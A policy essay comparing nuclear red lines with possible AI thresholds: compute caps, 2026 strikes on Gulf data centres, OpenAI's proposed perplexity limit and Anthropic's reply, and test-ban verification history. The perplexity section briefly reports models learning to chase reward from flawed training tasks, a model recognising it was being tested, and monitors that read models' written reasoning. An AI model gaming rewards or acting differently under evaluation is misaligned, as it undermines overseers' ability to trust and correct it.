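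President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold that California adopted in a 2025 law. It also covered any cluster able to perform 10^20 operations a second. The second threshold is better suited to outside observers, because analysts can estimate a cluster's capacity from overhead images of its buildings. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and it never applied to sites in China. But if Horinger's buildings are counted as a single cluster, the site passed 10^20 in August 2026, when a third building opened and roughly doubled its capacity. It had twice as many chips as in May but was otherwise much the same. Colossus 2 already has almost thirty times the threshold capacity.

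### Clusters without an opening day

A computing cluster comes online in stages, so it has no equivalent of the reactor start-up dates that served as deadlines at Osirak and al-Kibar. Horinger's first AI building began operating in June 2025, the second in May 2026 and the third that August. Epoch expects a fourth in December 2026 and a fifth in early 2028, and according to one report the campus could grow to fifty buildings.

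Even the builders may not know what the finished site will be. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* reports that OpenAI planned to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW and then moved the extra capacity elsewhere. Microsoft has since taken part in a 900 MW project next door. If the United States had promised to stop at the "completion" of Abilene, that word would have meant at least two different sites within about a year.

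After the last building opens, the company still has to run experiments, train a new model for weeks or months, and find out what it can do. A cluster twice as large lets the company finish the same training in half the time, or use twice as many operations in the same time. The extra capacity is valuable, but competitors have tended to catch up quickly. Since August 2024 the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months, so a record-breaking cluster has about a tenth of the largest cluster's capacity two years later.

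AI can also improve while the largest data center stays about the same size. *Largest AI Data Center*, an analysis from June 2026, forecast that no site would be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. A government that watched only the largest site would see little growth for a year or more, while METR's time horizons, at their recent pace, would grow tenfold in a year.

Better algorithms weaken the signal further, as Arnold argued against MAIM. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the computing needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. At that rate, work that takes 10^25 operations today would take an eighth as many in two years, and Horinger could do it in about seven hours. If two governments agreed on a maximum cluster size, they would have to keep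 lowering it to hold the danger constant, each time asking companies to switch off machines that had been legal the year before.

A developer can also divide training among several sites, but in ordinary training the chips compare results after every small adjustment to the model, which long-distance cables handle poorly. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind tested a method called DiLoCo, in which each group of chips makes hundreds of adjustments alone before sharing them. On a small language model, it did as well as the ordinary method with about 500 times less communication. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer* relays a Chinese claim that a network joining 40 cities reaches 98 per cent of the efficiency of a single data centre. Introl sells services to data centres, and the claim is weak evidence about training a leading model, so it is best treated as a sign of interest in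 the approach.

Six sites the size of Horinger would together have about as much power as New Carlisle, and none of them would stand out. But the developer would still need as many chips, so a limit on a country's total would be harder to evade than a limit on each site. A national limit would also be harder to check, since an inspector would have to find every cluster, and Epoch has located less than half of the world's capacity.

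### Would inspectors have to look inside?

In a chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses are hard for outsiders to tell apart and it has spread widely through the economy and the armed forces. They argue that inspectors need deep access to any technology whose uses look alike, but that if the technology is also widespread, this access exposes secrets that have nothing to do with the agreement.

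Nuclear energy is much easier than AI to inspect without exposing military secrets. An IAEA inspector who visits a power station learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft, so many governments have tolerated the visits. Vaynman and Volpe argue that an "IAEA for AI" would need to see algorithms, training data and how the military and companies use their models, and that no great power would allow this.

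One proposal is for leading states and companies to form a cartel that makes military AI recognisable, for example by running it on separate hardware and isolated networks. Rockets are offered as a precedent. In the 1960s, long-range missiles and space launchers were deployed in much the same way. By the 1970s, for reasons unrelated to arms control, the superpowers had put missiles in hardened silos and left launchers above ground, so anyone could tell them apart.

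This would help with weapons but do little about AGI, because a company could build AGI in a civilian data centre, for civilian customers, without breaking any of the cartel's rules. Vaynman and Volpe are less worried about that because they expect breakthroughs to be fairly public and rivals to stay close together. But Anthropic and OpenAI decided in 2026 to withhold their findings on encryption, so commercial developers don't always publish their most important results.

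Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, use Vaynman and Volpe's earlier work to reach a more hopeful conclusion about superintelligence. They agree that arms control for AI in general would probably fail. But they argue that a project to build superintelligence would differ from ordinary AI because it would need the very largest data centres, and that no economy would depend on it until it succeeded. Satellite images already show such construction, so checking it would reveal no new secrets. States could keep the training clusters separate from computers that run military AI, and also rely on whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into chips.

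They also argue that verification need not be very good. They compare the race to a trust dilemma, a game in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side and a mutual race 1. If only one side races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. Let p be the chance that the rival is holding back. Restraint is then worth 10p on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p). Restraint is better if

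10p > 1 + p, or p > 1/9.

A government would need to be only about 11 per cent confident that its rival would hold back, and a few satellites might provide that. But this figure depends heavily on the value of 2 assigned to racing alone. If racing alone were worth 9, a government would need to be 50 per cent confident. If it were worth more than 10, racing would be the better choice whatever the rival did, and no inspection could help. Katzke and Futerman set the value low because they think that even the winner would risk war, losing control of the system and the end of democracy at home. Leaders who think superintelligence would be safe in their own hands would set it much higher. Katzke and Futerman consider political will a bigger obstacle than technology.

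Katzke and Futerman's factual premise has also become weaker. The largest clusters of 2026 belong to companies that train models and sell access to them, so size alone doesn't distinguish a superintelligence project from a successful business. In a footnote, they concede that better algorithms or training across many sites would make control harder.

Much of the disagreement with Vaynman and Volpe is about what an agreement would limit. Outsiders can check a cap on cluster size fairly well without going inside the facilities. They can't check a ban on a particular use, such as automated AI research, without the kind of access that Vaynman and Volpe think states will refuse. A cap would be easier to agree on and enforce, but it might miss a dangerous project that used fewer chips.

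### Data centres under attack in 2026

Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Gulf on 1 and 2 March 2026, in the first days of the war with the United States and Israel. Amazon said that two in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) were "directly struck" and that a drone landed near the third, in Bahrain (Fortune, *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services*, 2026). Banking, payments and delivery apps failed across the region. Kahn (2026) writes in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that these were probably the first deliberate air strikes on data centres in any war.

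Iran's Fars News Agency said Iran deliberately targeted the Bahrain site because of such centres' role in "supporting the enemy's military and intelligence activities". The American military runs some of its work on Amazon's cloud, including its use of Anthropic's model Claude for some intelligence tasks. Amazon would not comment on the Iranian claim, and it is not known whether the strikes affected any military work. NDTV's *Why Iran's Drone Strikes On Data Centres Signal A New War Frontier* also mentions a reported American or Israeli strike on a data centre in Tehran that month.

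On 31 March Iran threatened American technology companies by name. Two days later its Revolutionary Guards claimed to have hit an Oracle data centre in Dubai and an Amazon data centre in Bahrain, calling this a response to "the killing of Iranians" (bne IntelliNews, *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres*, 2026). In July the Guards claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main site in Bahrain with cruise missiles (TechSpot, *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*, 2026). Their stated reason was American attacks on civilian infrastructure at Darkhovin, in south-west Iran (Williams, *An Amazon data center in Bahrain destroyed*, 2026).

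The threat most closely related to AGI was against the Stargate UAE data centre. In early April, Iran's Revolutionary Guards released a video promising its "complete and utter annihilation". The video opens with a satellite view of the site, according to The Next Web's *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI's $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026). But Tarre's *Iran threat puts Stargate UAE data centre in focus* (2026) quotes Iran's condition that it would retaliate if the United States carried out its threats against Iranian power plants. Iran's red line was therefore an attack on its electricity supply, and it threatened the data centre to deter one.

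None of these statements gives AI progress as a reason. Egypt Independent's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) describes the strikes as part of Iran's strategy of answering military force with economic pain, and Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) stresses that the sites also served the American military. The choice of targets fits both explanations. Stargate UAE was half-built in Epoch's latest picture, from November 2025, and Epoch expected no working chips there until December 2026. The Amazon sites ran everyday business software. An attacker trying to stop AGI development would have chosen targets elsewhere, mostly in Texas, Indiana and Tennessee. AI was relevant to the strikes only as a tool the American military was already using.

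Iran was also already at war when it launched the drones, and neither Bahrain nor the UAE has nuclear weapons. The strikes are therefore weak evidence of whether China or the United States would start a war over the other's data centres, but they do show that such buildings are fragile. Kahn quotes Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a research organisation, warning that an attacker can shut down a site by hitting some of its chillers. These are part of the outdoor cooling equipment that helps analysts estimate a site's power.

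In September, six people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the UAE was revising its plans for a 5-gigawatt AI complex because of the war (The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, 2026). *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) reports that a dispersed network of smaller, hardened sites will replace the single ten-square-mile campus. A government that threatened to bomb large clusters to prevent AGI would give its rival the same reason to spread them out, which would make them harder to count.

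## The 2026 proposal to limit AI by a single measurement

A cap on data centres limits the machines that produce AI models, but better algorithms can make it ineffective. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed limiting the models themselves, using a number that every laboratory could report. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made the technical case on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and base shared safety standards on it. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman followed on 30 November with OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

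*People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a short commentary, quotes two principles from Altman and Brockman: there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and companies should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Downes thought this was a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. Altman and Brockman had proposed a threshold but not yet a red line because, as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a laboratory that crossed it.

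*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki as expecting "further transformative capabilities" once the logarithm of perplexity fell to between 0.68 and 0.7. He wanted developers to agree on a first limit and not pass it until they reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example of a milestone was a successor to today's monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out as it works.

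### How to calculate perplexity

A language model begins its training by learning to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text. This stage is called pretraining. To test the result, developers take a text the model has not seen and record the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. If the text has N tokens and those probabilities are p₁ to p_N, the loss is

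L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N,

and perplexity is e^L. The loss is therefore the logarithm of perplexity, and lower is better.

Suppose a model gives the four tokens in a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. The natural logarithms add up to −4.61, so the average loss per token is 1.15 and the perplexity is 3.16. This average uncertainty is about the same as in a choice among three equally likely tokens.

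Pachocki thinks this simple skill underlies most of what AI can do. A model that predicts the last line of a proof well has probably learned some mathematics. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives his loss figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. If the losses use natural logarithms, perplexity fell from 2.7 to 2.1, and his window lies at about 2.0.

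The loss is now falling much faster. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old pace and less than five months at the new one. But the figures cover only 13 models, tested on a text from OpenAI's own codebase. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured the loss. The blogger doubts this but notes that OpenAI admitted the test text was small.

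### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic answered on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published the company's losses. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, welcomed Pachocki's article and agreed that loss is an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology news service 机器之心, reproduces many of the figures. The scores in the last column come from Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many tests.

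| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased Anthropic model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Pretraining loss doesn't measure what a model learns afterwards through reinforcement learning, when developers reward it for solving problems, writing code and behaving well. OpenAI's o1 had the same pretraining loss as GPT-4o but scored far higher. A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable.

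A limit on loss could still slow progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found that among downloadable models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose about half as fast as those of the best downloadable models overall (confidence interval 35 to 75 per cent). If this held for the leading laboratories, a limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure the slowdown would be that large, because companies that could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else.

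Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game. Developers usually want good test results, but under a limit they would want bad ones. According to 机器之心, he suggests that a company could adjust the last part of pretraining, or add a second training goal, so that the loss looked worse while the finished model was just as good. The company would lose almost nothing by doing this, because customers don't pay for low loss. It could look worse on a broad test of abilities only by making its product worse or lying.

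He also worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning, which he considers more dangerous. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of simulated tasks, and a flaw in how a task awards points can teach a model to chase points instead of doing what people want. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Anthropic has evidence linking flawed tasks to some recent incidents.

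Kaplan offered some evidence that stronger pretraining helps. In automated audits of four recent Claude models, the score for misbehaviour fell from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest. But the largest was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, which may have lowered its score. Kaplan conceded that stronger pretraining also carries a risk, because a model may need to write out less of its reasoning, leaving less for monitors to read. Anthropic and OpenAI both sell models that depend on both stages of training, so neither is impartial about which stage to limit.

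Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add measures of finished models' capabilities, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* already gives figures on AI's share of the company's research. Using several measures would make the limit harder to evade than using a single number, but it would give two governments more to argue about, as with Singh's five red lines for Iran.

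### Who has agreed to anything

So far, the discussion has been among American companies. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a White House accord of 29 September in which six of them made voluntary safety commitments. Altman presented perplexity as a way to advance the accord's goals. As of early December, no government was publicly known to have endorsed a perplexity limit, and no leading Chinese developer was known to have responded to the proposal. Chinese readers could follow the discussion, since two Chinese outlets covered Kaplan's reply on 5 December.

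The losses in the table are not directly comparable between Anthropic and OpenAI. The table gives Anthropic's first Claude model, from March 2023, a loss of 0.313, far below anything OpenAI has reached and well past Pachocki's window. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic divides text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers the average loss per token. If the four-token text above were cut into six tokens and the model predicted the whole of it equally well, the total loss of 4.61 would be divided by six instead of four, and the average would fall from 1.15 to 0.77. Anthropic also cannot have tested its models on OpenAI's private code, so the two companies' losses were measured on different text.

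### The 150-kiloton ceiling

The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar problem with a limit on nuclear tests. In July 1974 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited underground explosions above 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Like the one-year breakout time in the Iran deal, the 150-kiloton limit was a constructed focal point. Both governments said they would observe the limit from March 1976, although neither had ratified the treaty.

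Each had to judge the other's explosions from far away. Seismologists measured the waves that arrived at distant stations and calculated a magnitude, on a scale where one more unit means ten times the amplitude. They then converted the magnitude, m, into an explosive yield, Y, in kilotons. The formula depends on the rocks. Commonly used versions for the two main test sites are

Nevada: m = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀ Y

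Eastern Kazakhstan: m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y.

The hot rock deep beneath Nevada absorbs more of the seismic wave than the older, colder rock beneath the Soviet site in Kazakhstan. A 150-kiloton explosion would therefore register a magnitude of about 5.68 in Nevada and 6.08 in Kazakhstan. An analyst who put 6.08 into the Nevada formula would get about 460 kilotons and wrongly accuse the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit threefold.

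American officials knew about the difference and corrected for some of it, but many seismologists thought the correction was too small. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that several Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty. The CIA lowered its estimates of Soviet yields by about a fifth in 1986, and in 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the tests were consistent with the 150-kiloton limit. The accusation probably came from a mistake about geology, though it also suited officials who distrusted Moscow and opposed further limits on testing.

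Under the treaty, each side would tell the other about the geology of its test sites and the yields of some past explosions, so that analysts could work out the right formula. But they would exchange this information only on ratification, and the Reagan administration would not ratify a treaty it thought it could not verify. MIRI finds the same circular problem in MAIM.

The two governments solved this problem with two joint experiments. Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and Americans measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan on 14 September. The Americans lowered a cable into a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread through the rock, and they could calculate the yield from how fast the cable shortened, without relying on distant seismometers. Each side also recorded the seismic waves and disclosed the yields of five earlier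 tests. Analysts could then compare known yields with the magnitudes they had recorded and correct their formulas.

A new protocol in 1990 gave each side the right to measure the other's larger tests on site, with devices to keep the measuring equipment from revealing secrets about the bomb's design. The treaty entered into force that December, seven weeks after the last Soviet nuclear test.

### What a limit on AI would need

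Differences in how models split text into tokens are easier to correct for than differences in the rock at nuclear test sites. Governments could choose one secret text, have every model predict it, and compare the total loss instead of the average per token. They would still have to agree on the text. A model trained mostly on Chinese would do worse on an English text than its general ability would suggest, so each side would want a say in the text's mix of languages and subjects.

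Getting access to the models would be much harder. Seismic waves cross borders even if the testing country doesn't cooperate, but nobody can calculate a model's loss without running it. Outsiders can measure the loss when a company lets anyone download the version of a model that comes straight from pretraining. Many Chinese companies release their models' weights, which makes some of their work easier to check than OpenAI's or Anthropic's, but the models that matter most to a rival are the unreleased ones. According to 机器之心, both American companies have promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Beijing would have little reason to trust evaluators chosen by American companies, so it would need to send its own and admit Americans in return.

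A counterpart to the 1988 experiments might start with older models, since fewer of their details are still secret. Each country could let the other's specialists measure the loss of several models and then test what the finished versions can do. This would show whether the same loss corresponds to similar abilities in both countries. Negotiators would have to repeat the measurements with each new generation of models, because the relationship between loss and ability can change. 机器之心 reports that when the loss of OpenAI's models began falling faster in 2026, METR found no comparable acceleration in capability scores.

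The nuclear limit was also hard to evade. A country can muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavern, but for one above 150 kilotons the cavern would have to be impractically big. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes restricting the computing that companies use to make AI more capable. It usefully suggests that a definition should still slow progress when companies adjust their work to get around it, and that reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to apply it. Experts could mostly agree on how to apply a common test of loss, but Kaplan's examples suggest that the test would not slow companies that worked around it unless inspectors could also examine how they had trained their models.

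The treaty's negotiators also agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. A similar allowance in an AI agreement would have to cover uncertainty in the measurement and errors in predicting a model's loss before training. The agreement would also have to specify what happens after a serious breach. A company that had promised to pause could stop training, but a foreign government would want to know what happened to the model that had already crossed the limit.

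The order of negotiation would matter more than it did in 1974, when the superpowers agreed on a limit first and spent the next sixteen years settling how to measure it, while they continued testing below the limit. At the pace Cotra and Denain found, OpenAI's loss would fall from 0.70 to 0.68, the whole of Pachocki's window, in about seven weeks. Rivals would therefore need to agree on how to measure loss, and have inspectors in place, before they chose the limit.

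## What the nuclear and AI cases share and where they differ

The same five questions apply to a perplexity limit, a reactor's start-up date and a nuclear test, even though these are very different things for a government to watch. The table gives the answers for the main cases, along with whether anyone crossed the threshold and whether force followed.

| Threshold | Visible to outsiders? | Agreed meaning? | Early enough? | Tracks the danger? | Hard to evade? | Crossed? | Did force follow? |
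|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Soviet and Chinese tests, 1949 and 1964 | Yes | Yes | Only to limit an arsenal | Partly | No | Yes | No |
| Missiles in Cuba, 1962 | Yes | Mostly | Barely | Disputed | Partly | Yes | A blockade |
| Israel "introducing" nuclear weapons, from the 1960s | Only if tested or announced | No | No | No | No | Disputed | No |
| Reactor start-up in Iraq, 1981, and Syria, 2007 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Yes, beforehand |
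| Pakistan's 5 per cent limit, 1984 | Only to spies | Mostly | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | No |
| Iran's stock of 20 per cent uranium, 2012 | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Partly | No | Yes, years later | Only long afterwards |
| Iran enriching to 90 per cent | Until June 2025 | Yes | Barely | Poorly | No | Not publicly known | Yes, without it |
| Iran "rebuilding", 2026 | Poorly | No | Yes | Partly | No | Disputed | Yes |
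| AI doing all AI research | No | Partly | Disputed | Yes | No | Not publicly known | No |
| A declaration of AGI | Yes | No | Unclear | No | No | Informally, in 2026 | No |
| The Riemann proof, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Loosely | No | Yes | No |
| Clusters above 10^20 operations a second | Mostly | No | Yes | Loosely | No | Yes | Not over AI progress |
| A perplexity limit, proposed in 2026 | No | No | Unclear | Loosely | No | No limit set | No |

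No nuclear or AI threshold gets a clear yes to all five questions. The two reactor start-ups come closest, and they are also the clearest cases of an attacker using a threshold to time a strike. Among the AI thresholds, the fully automated research that worries Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) corresponds most closely to the danger, but outsiders cannot see it.

### Physics and the choice of a line

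Governments can use nuclear physics to measure or calculate what they need to check. An explosion leaves isotopes in known proportions, and a formula gives the work needed to enrich uranium from 60 to 90 per cent. They have nothing comparable for AI, because training a harmless model uses the same additions and multiplications as training a dangerous one, and a model usually differs from its predecessor only in degree.

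But physics did not determine which line a government defended. Israel drew its line for Iran at the capability to make a weapon and the United States drew its line at the weapon itself, though both had the same inspection reports. No government drew a line for Japan. In Syria, Olmert treated the reactor's start-up date as a deadline for bombing it, while Bush treated the same date as a deadline for diplomacy. In 1964 American officials told other governments that a Chinese test did not matter much. Governments seem to have decided how much they feared a rival, and what they would lose by attacking, before they settled on a line.

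Governments could choose a red line for AI in the same way, so in this respect the two technologies differ less than the threshold argument suggests. They differ much more in whether anyone could tell that a rival had crossed the line. Karl Mueller, in his chapter of Kreps and colleagues, notes that an explicit red line makes a threat more credible but reduces flexibility, which leaders value. He adds that American and Russian leaders have often failed to carry out such threats in the past decade. A government that might never detect a breach has even less reason to commit itself to a red line.

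### Crossing a line and being attacked

Crossing a nuclear threshold was neither necessary nor sufficient for an attack. Israel bombed the Iraqi and Syrian reactors before they started operating, and nobody attacked the Soviet Union, China or Pakistan for crossing clear thresholds.

These are a few famous cases, so they cannot show how often thresholds lead to war. They also understate the effect of thresholds, because when a red line works there is no crossing to record. In 2013, by the usual estimate, Iran kept its stock of 20 per cent enriched uranium gas below Netanyahu's limit. Begin and Olmert acted because they expected a crossing soon. A government could also act on a forecast about AI, but it would have no construction site from which to estimate when the crossing would happen.

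Mueller describes two steps to war over AI. The race must first give leaders a motive to use force, and they must then decide that using it is a good idea. A threshold can help with that decision by marking when to act. In most of the nuclear cases, though, expected retaliation and the chance of success seem to have mattered more.

### Seen by everyone

Some AI thresholds are easier to observe than nuclear ones. Detecting a nuclear test could require aircraft with paper filters to collect fallout, but Beijing needed no special equipment to learn that Greg Brockman had welcomed the AGI era, and anyone with the right software could check the Riemann proof. However, a foreign government could not learn from either event how much power had shifted.

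The constructed nuclear limits were better in this respect because arithmetic linked them to physical quantities, such as the number of centrifuges or the size of a seismic wave. No one can calculate military strength from a declaration of AGI, a proof or a cluster's capacity. One company's announcement also doesn't show the gap between rivals, which IAPS thinks matters most.

A threshold that everyone can see may therefore mislead everyone at once. Mueller advises the leading country not to oversell AGI's military value if its rival feels insecure. He concedes that the American government has much less influence over this than companies and individuals, who have strong reasons to oversell AGI to investors. Import AI describes a related dilemma for people who work on AI policy. Explaining to leaders how powerful AI might become could make them more willing to attack, but the alternative is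 to leave them uninformed and hope that powerful AI is stabilizing when it arrives.

### Does ambiguity put war off or bring it forward?

According to the threshold argument, the lack of a clear line makes war less likely. In her chapter in Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps starts from the same ambiguity and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. She draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who showed how one state's efforts to protect itself can frighten another. If states cannot tell defensive preparations from offensive ones, they assume the worst, and may think it safer to strike now than to face a stronger enemy later. Kreps calls the years before AGI arrives the "pre-AGI zone" and thinks they are more dangerous than its arrival, because states will know so little about one another's abilities, intentions and red lines.

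She cites the period from 1945 to 1962 as evidence, when American and Soviet leaders were deeply unsure of each other and went through crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. The period only partly supports her argument. There were several near misses but no preventive war between the two powers, and the worst crisis was over missiles in Cuba, one of the clearest red lines in the table.

Kreps would shorten the dangerous period by developing AGI faster, with enough openness for the main governments to follow one another's progress. She also hopes that AGI would help leaders foresee how a rival would react to sanctions or a blockade. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher writing in the same collection, thinks speed is the problem, because companies in a hurry neglect safety and the balance between countries could change within weeks or months. The Cold War powers had years to develop their ideas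 about deterrence and build military contacts.

The two also disagree about how long the ambiguity will last. Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If he is closer to right, the ambiguous period will be short, as Kreps would like. But she also wanted openness, and so far there has been more speed than openness. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, are withholding what they found about encryption.

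A more specific argument for early attack is that nobody may recognise the decisive moment until it has passed. A government that expects this has to attack well beforehand or accept the risk, like an air force that does not know when a reactor will start. Brundage warns that if a state believed its rival would soon be able to neutralise its nuclear weapons, the pressure to strike first could become overwhelming "even with incomplete information". MAIM would increase this pressure. Arnold's article in AI Frontiers notes that it relies mainly on preventive sabotage, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation. Sabotage has to come before the other side acts, so a government cannot wait as it could if it planned only to retaliate.

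*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) formalizes this argument. In its model, a state can invest in weapons that would shift the balance of power. If its rival can see the investment perfectly, there is peace, because the threat of preventive war deters the state from investing. If the rival cannot see it, the state may be tempted to arm in secret and present the result as an accomplished fact. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence. On this account, war is more likely when a rival cannot see whether a state is crossing the threshold.

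Israel's attack on Iran in June 2025, over an advance that American intelligence had not confirmed, fits the model well. The Pakistani and Israeli nuclear programmes fit it badly, since both countries hid their work and neither suffered a preventive attack. The model is also hard to apply to AI because it concerns military investments that a government chooses to make. Companies build data centres mainly to make money, and a government may be unable to stop a commercial boom even if a rival threatens it.

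A formal model also supports the view that ambiguity favours delay. Most models of preventive war assume that states know how power will shift. *Peaceful Uncertainty* instead has states estimate future shifts from past and present capabilities. War over a coming shift remains possible, but the model predicts less of it than the older ones do.

The example used earlier to explain Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* shows why doubt can have this effect. In that example, fighting now was worth 50 to the declining state, and a shift in power would leave it with about 10. Suppose the state is unsure whether power will shift, and would keep about 60 if it doesn't. It should then fight only if it thinks a shift is more than 20 per cent likely. If each side lost 40 by fighting instead of 10, fighting now would be worth only 20, and a shift would leave the declining state with about nothing. It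 should then fight only if it thinks a shift is more than 67 per cent likely.

Doubt therefore does most to prevent war when war would be ruinous, as it would be between the United States and China. It does much less to prevent low-risk, deniable sabotage, because a modest suspicion might be enough to prompt it.

The size of the feared shift also matters. In his chapter of Kreps and colleagues, Fearon doubts that AGI would let any country safely disarm a nuclear rival, because nobody could test such an attack in realistic conditions and the defender could use decoys or other ways of delivering its weapons. Mueller points out that a leader who believed otherwise might still attack. But he adds that China might not want to, because it could let American companies go first, copy their work and try to put it to better use. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI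 that belonged to a private company.

RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a research summary republished in Argentina, allows that uncertainty about AGI might make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, or might discourage leaders from taking great risks while the size and nearness of the danger are unclear. Which effect is stronger probably depends on what leaders are unsure about. Doubts about a rival's progress can lead them to act or to wait. Doubts about whether an attack would work or how the rival would retaliate, both of which are substantial in the case of AI, mostly favour waiting.

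### Poker chips and an unknown threshold

A threshold known to all sides can also help rivals avoid a danger together. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested this with 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany, in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to 20 poker chips for the group, the first ten at 10 cents each and the next ten at €1 each. Every chip bought paid each group member 5 cents. But if the group bought too few chips, each member lost €15.

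In half the games, players knew that the group needed 150 chips. In the other half, they knew only that the number lay between 100 and 200, and a computerised wheel picked the exact number after they had paid. In half the games of each kind, the loss also varied between €10 and €20, which made little difference. Before buying, players proposed a group target and pledged an amount, but neither was binding.

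When players knew the threshold, 18 of the 20 groups reached it. When they did not, 16 of the 20 groups bought so few chips that they were certain to lose. The other four had at least an 80 per cent chance of losing, and all four lost. In the games where only the threshold was uncertain, players proposed an average target of 166 chips, pledged about 158 between them and bought 77.

When the ten players knew the threshold was 150 chips, buying 15 each was an obvious focal point. Cheating also lost money. If the other nine bought 15 each, a player who bought five fewer €1 chips saved €5 but lost €15. When the threshold was unknown, only 200 chips were sure to be enough, so everyone had to buy all 20. But if the others did so, any player who didn't buy the ten €1 chips saved €10 and raised the chance of losing €15 by only ten percentage points, an expected cost of €1.50, plus 50 cents in lost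 payments.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, asked how much uncertainty it takes for cooperation to collapse. If the threshold could lie anywhere in a range R chips wide, one more chip within that range reduces a player's expected loss by €15/R and pays the player 5 cents. A €1 chip is therefore worth buying if

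15/R + 0.05 ≥ 1, or R ≤ 15.8.

They compared five ranges, with ten groups of ten students in each.

| Range of possible thresholds | Value to the buyer of one more €1 chip | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05 if it completes the total | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | None | 55% |
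| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | None | 18% |

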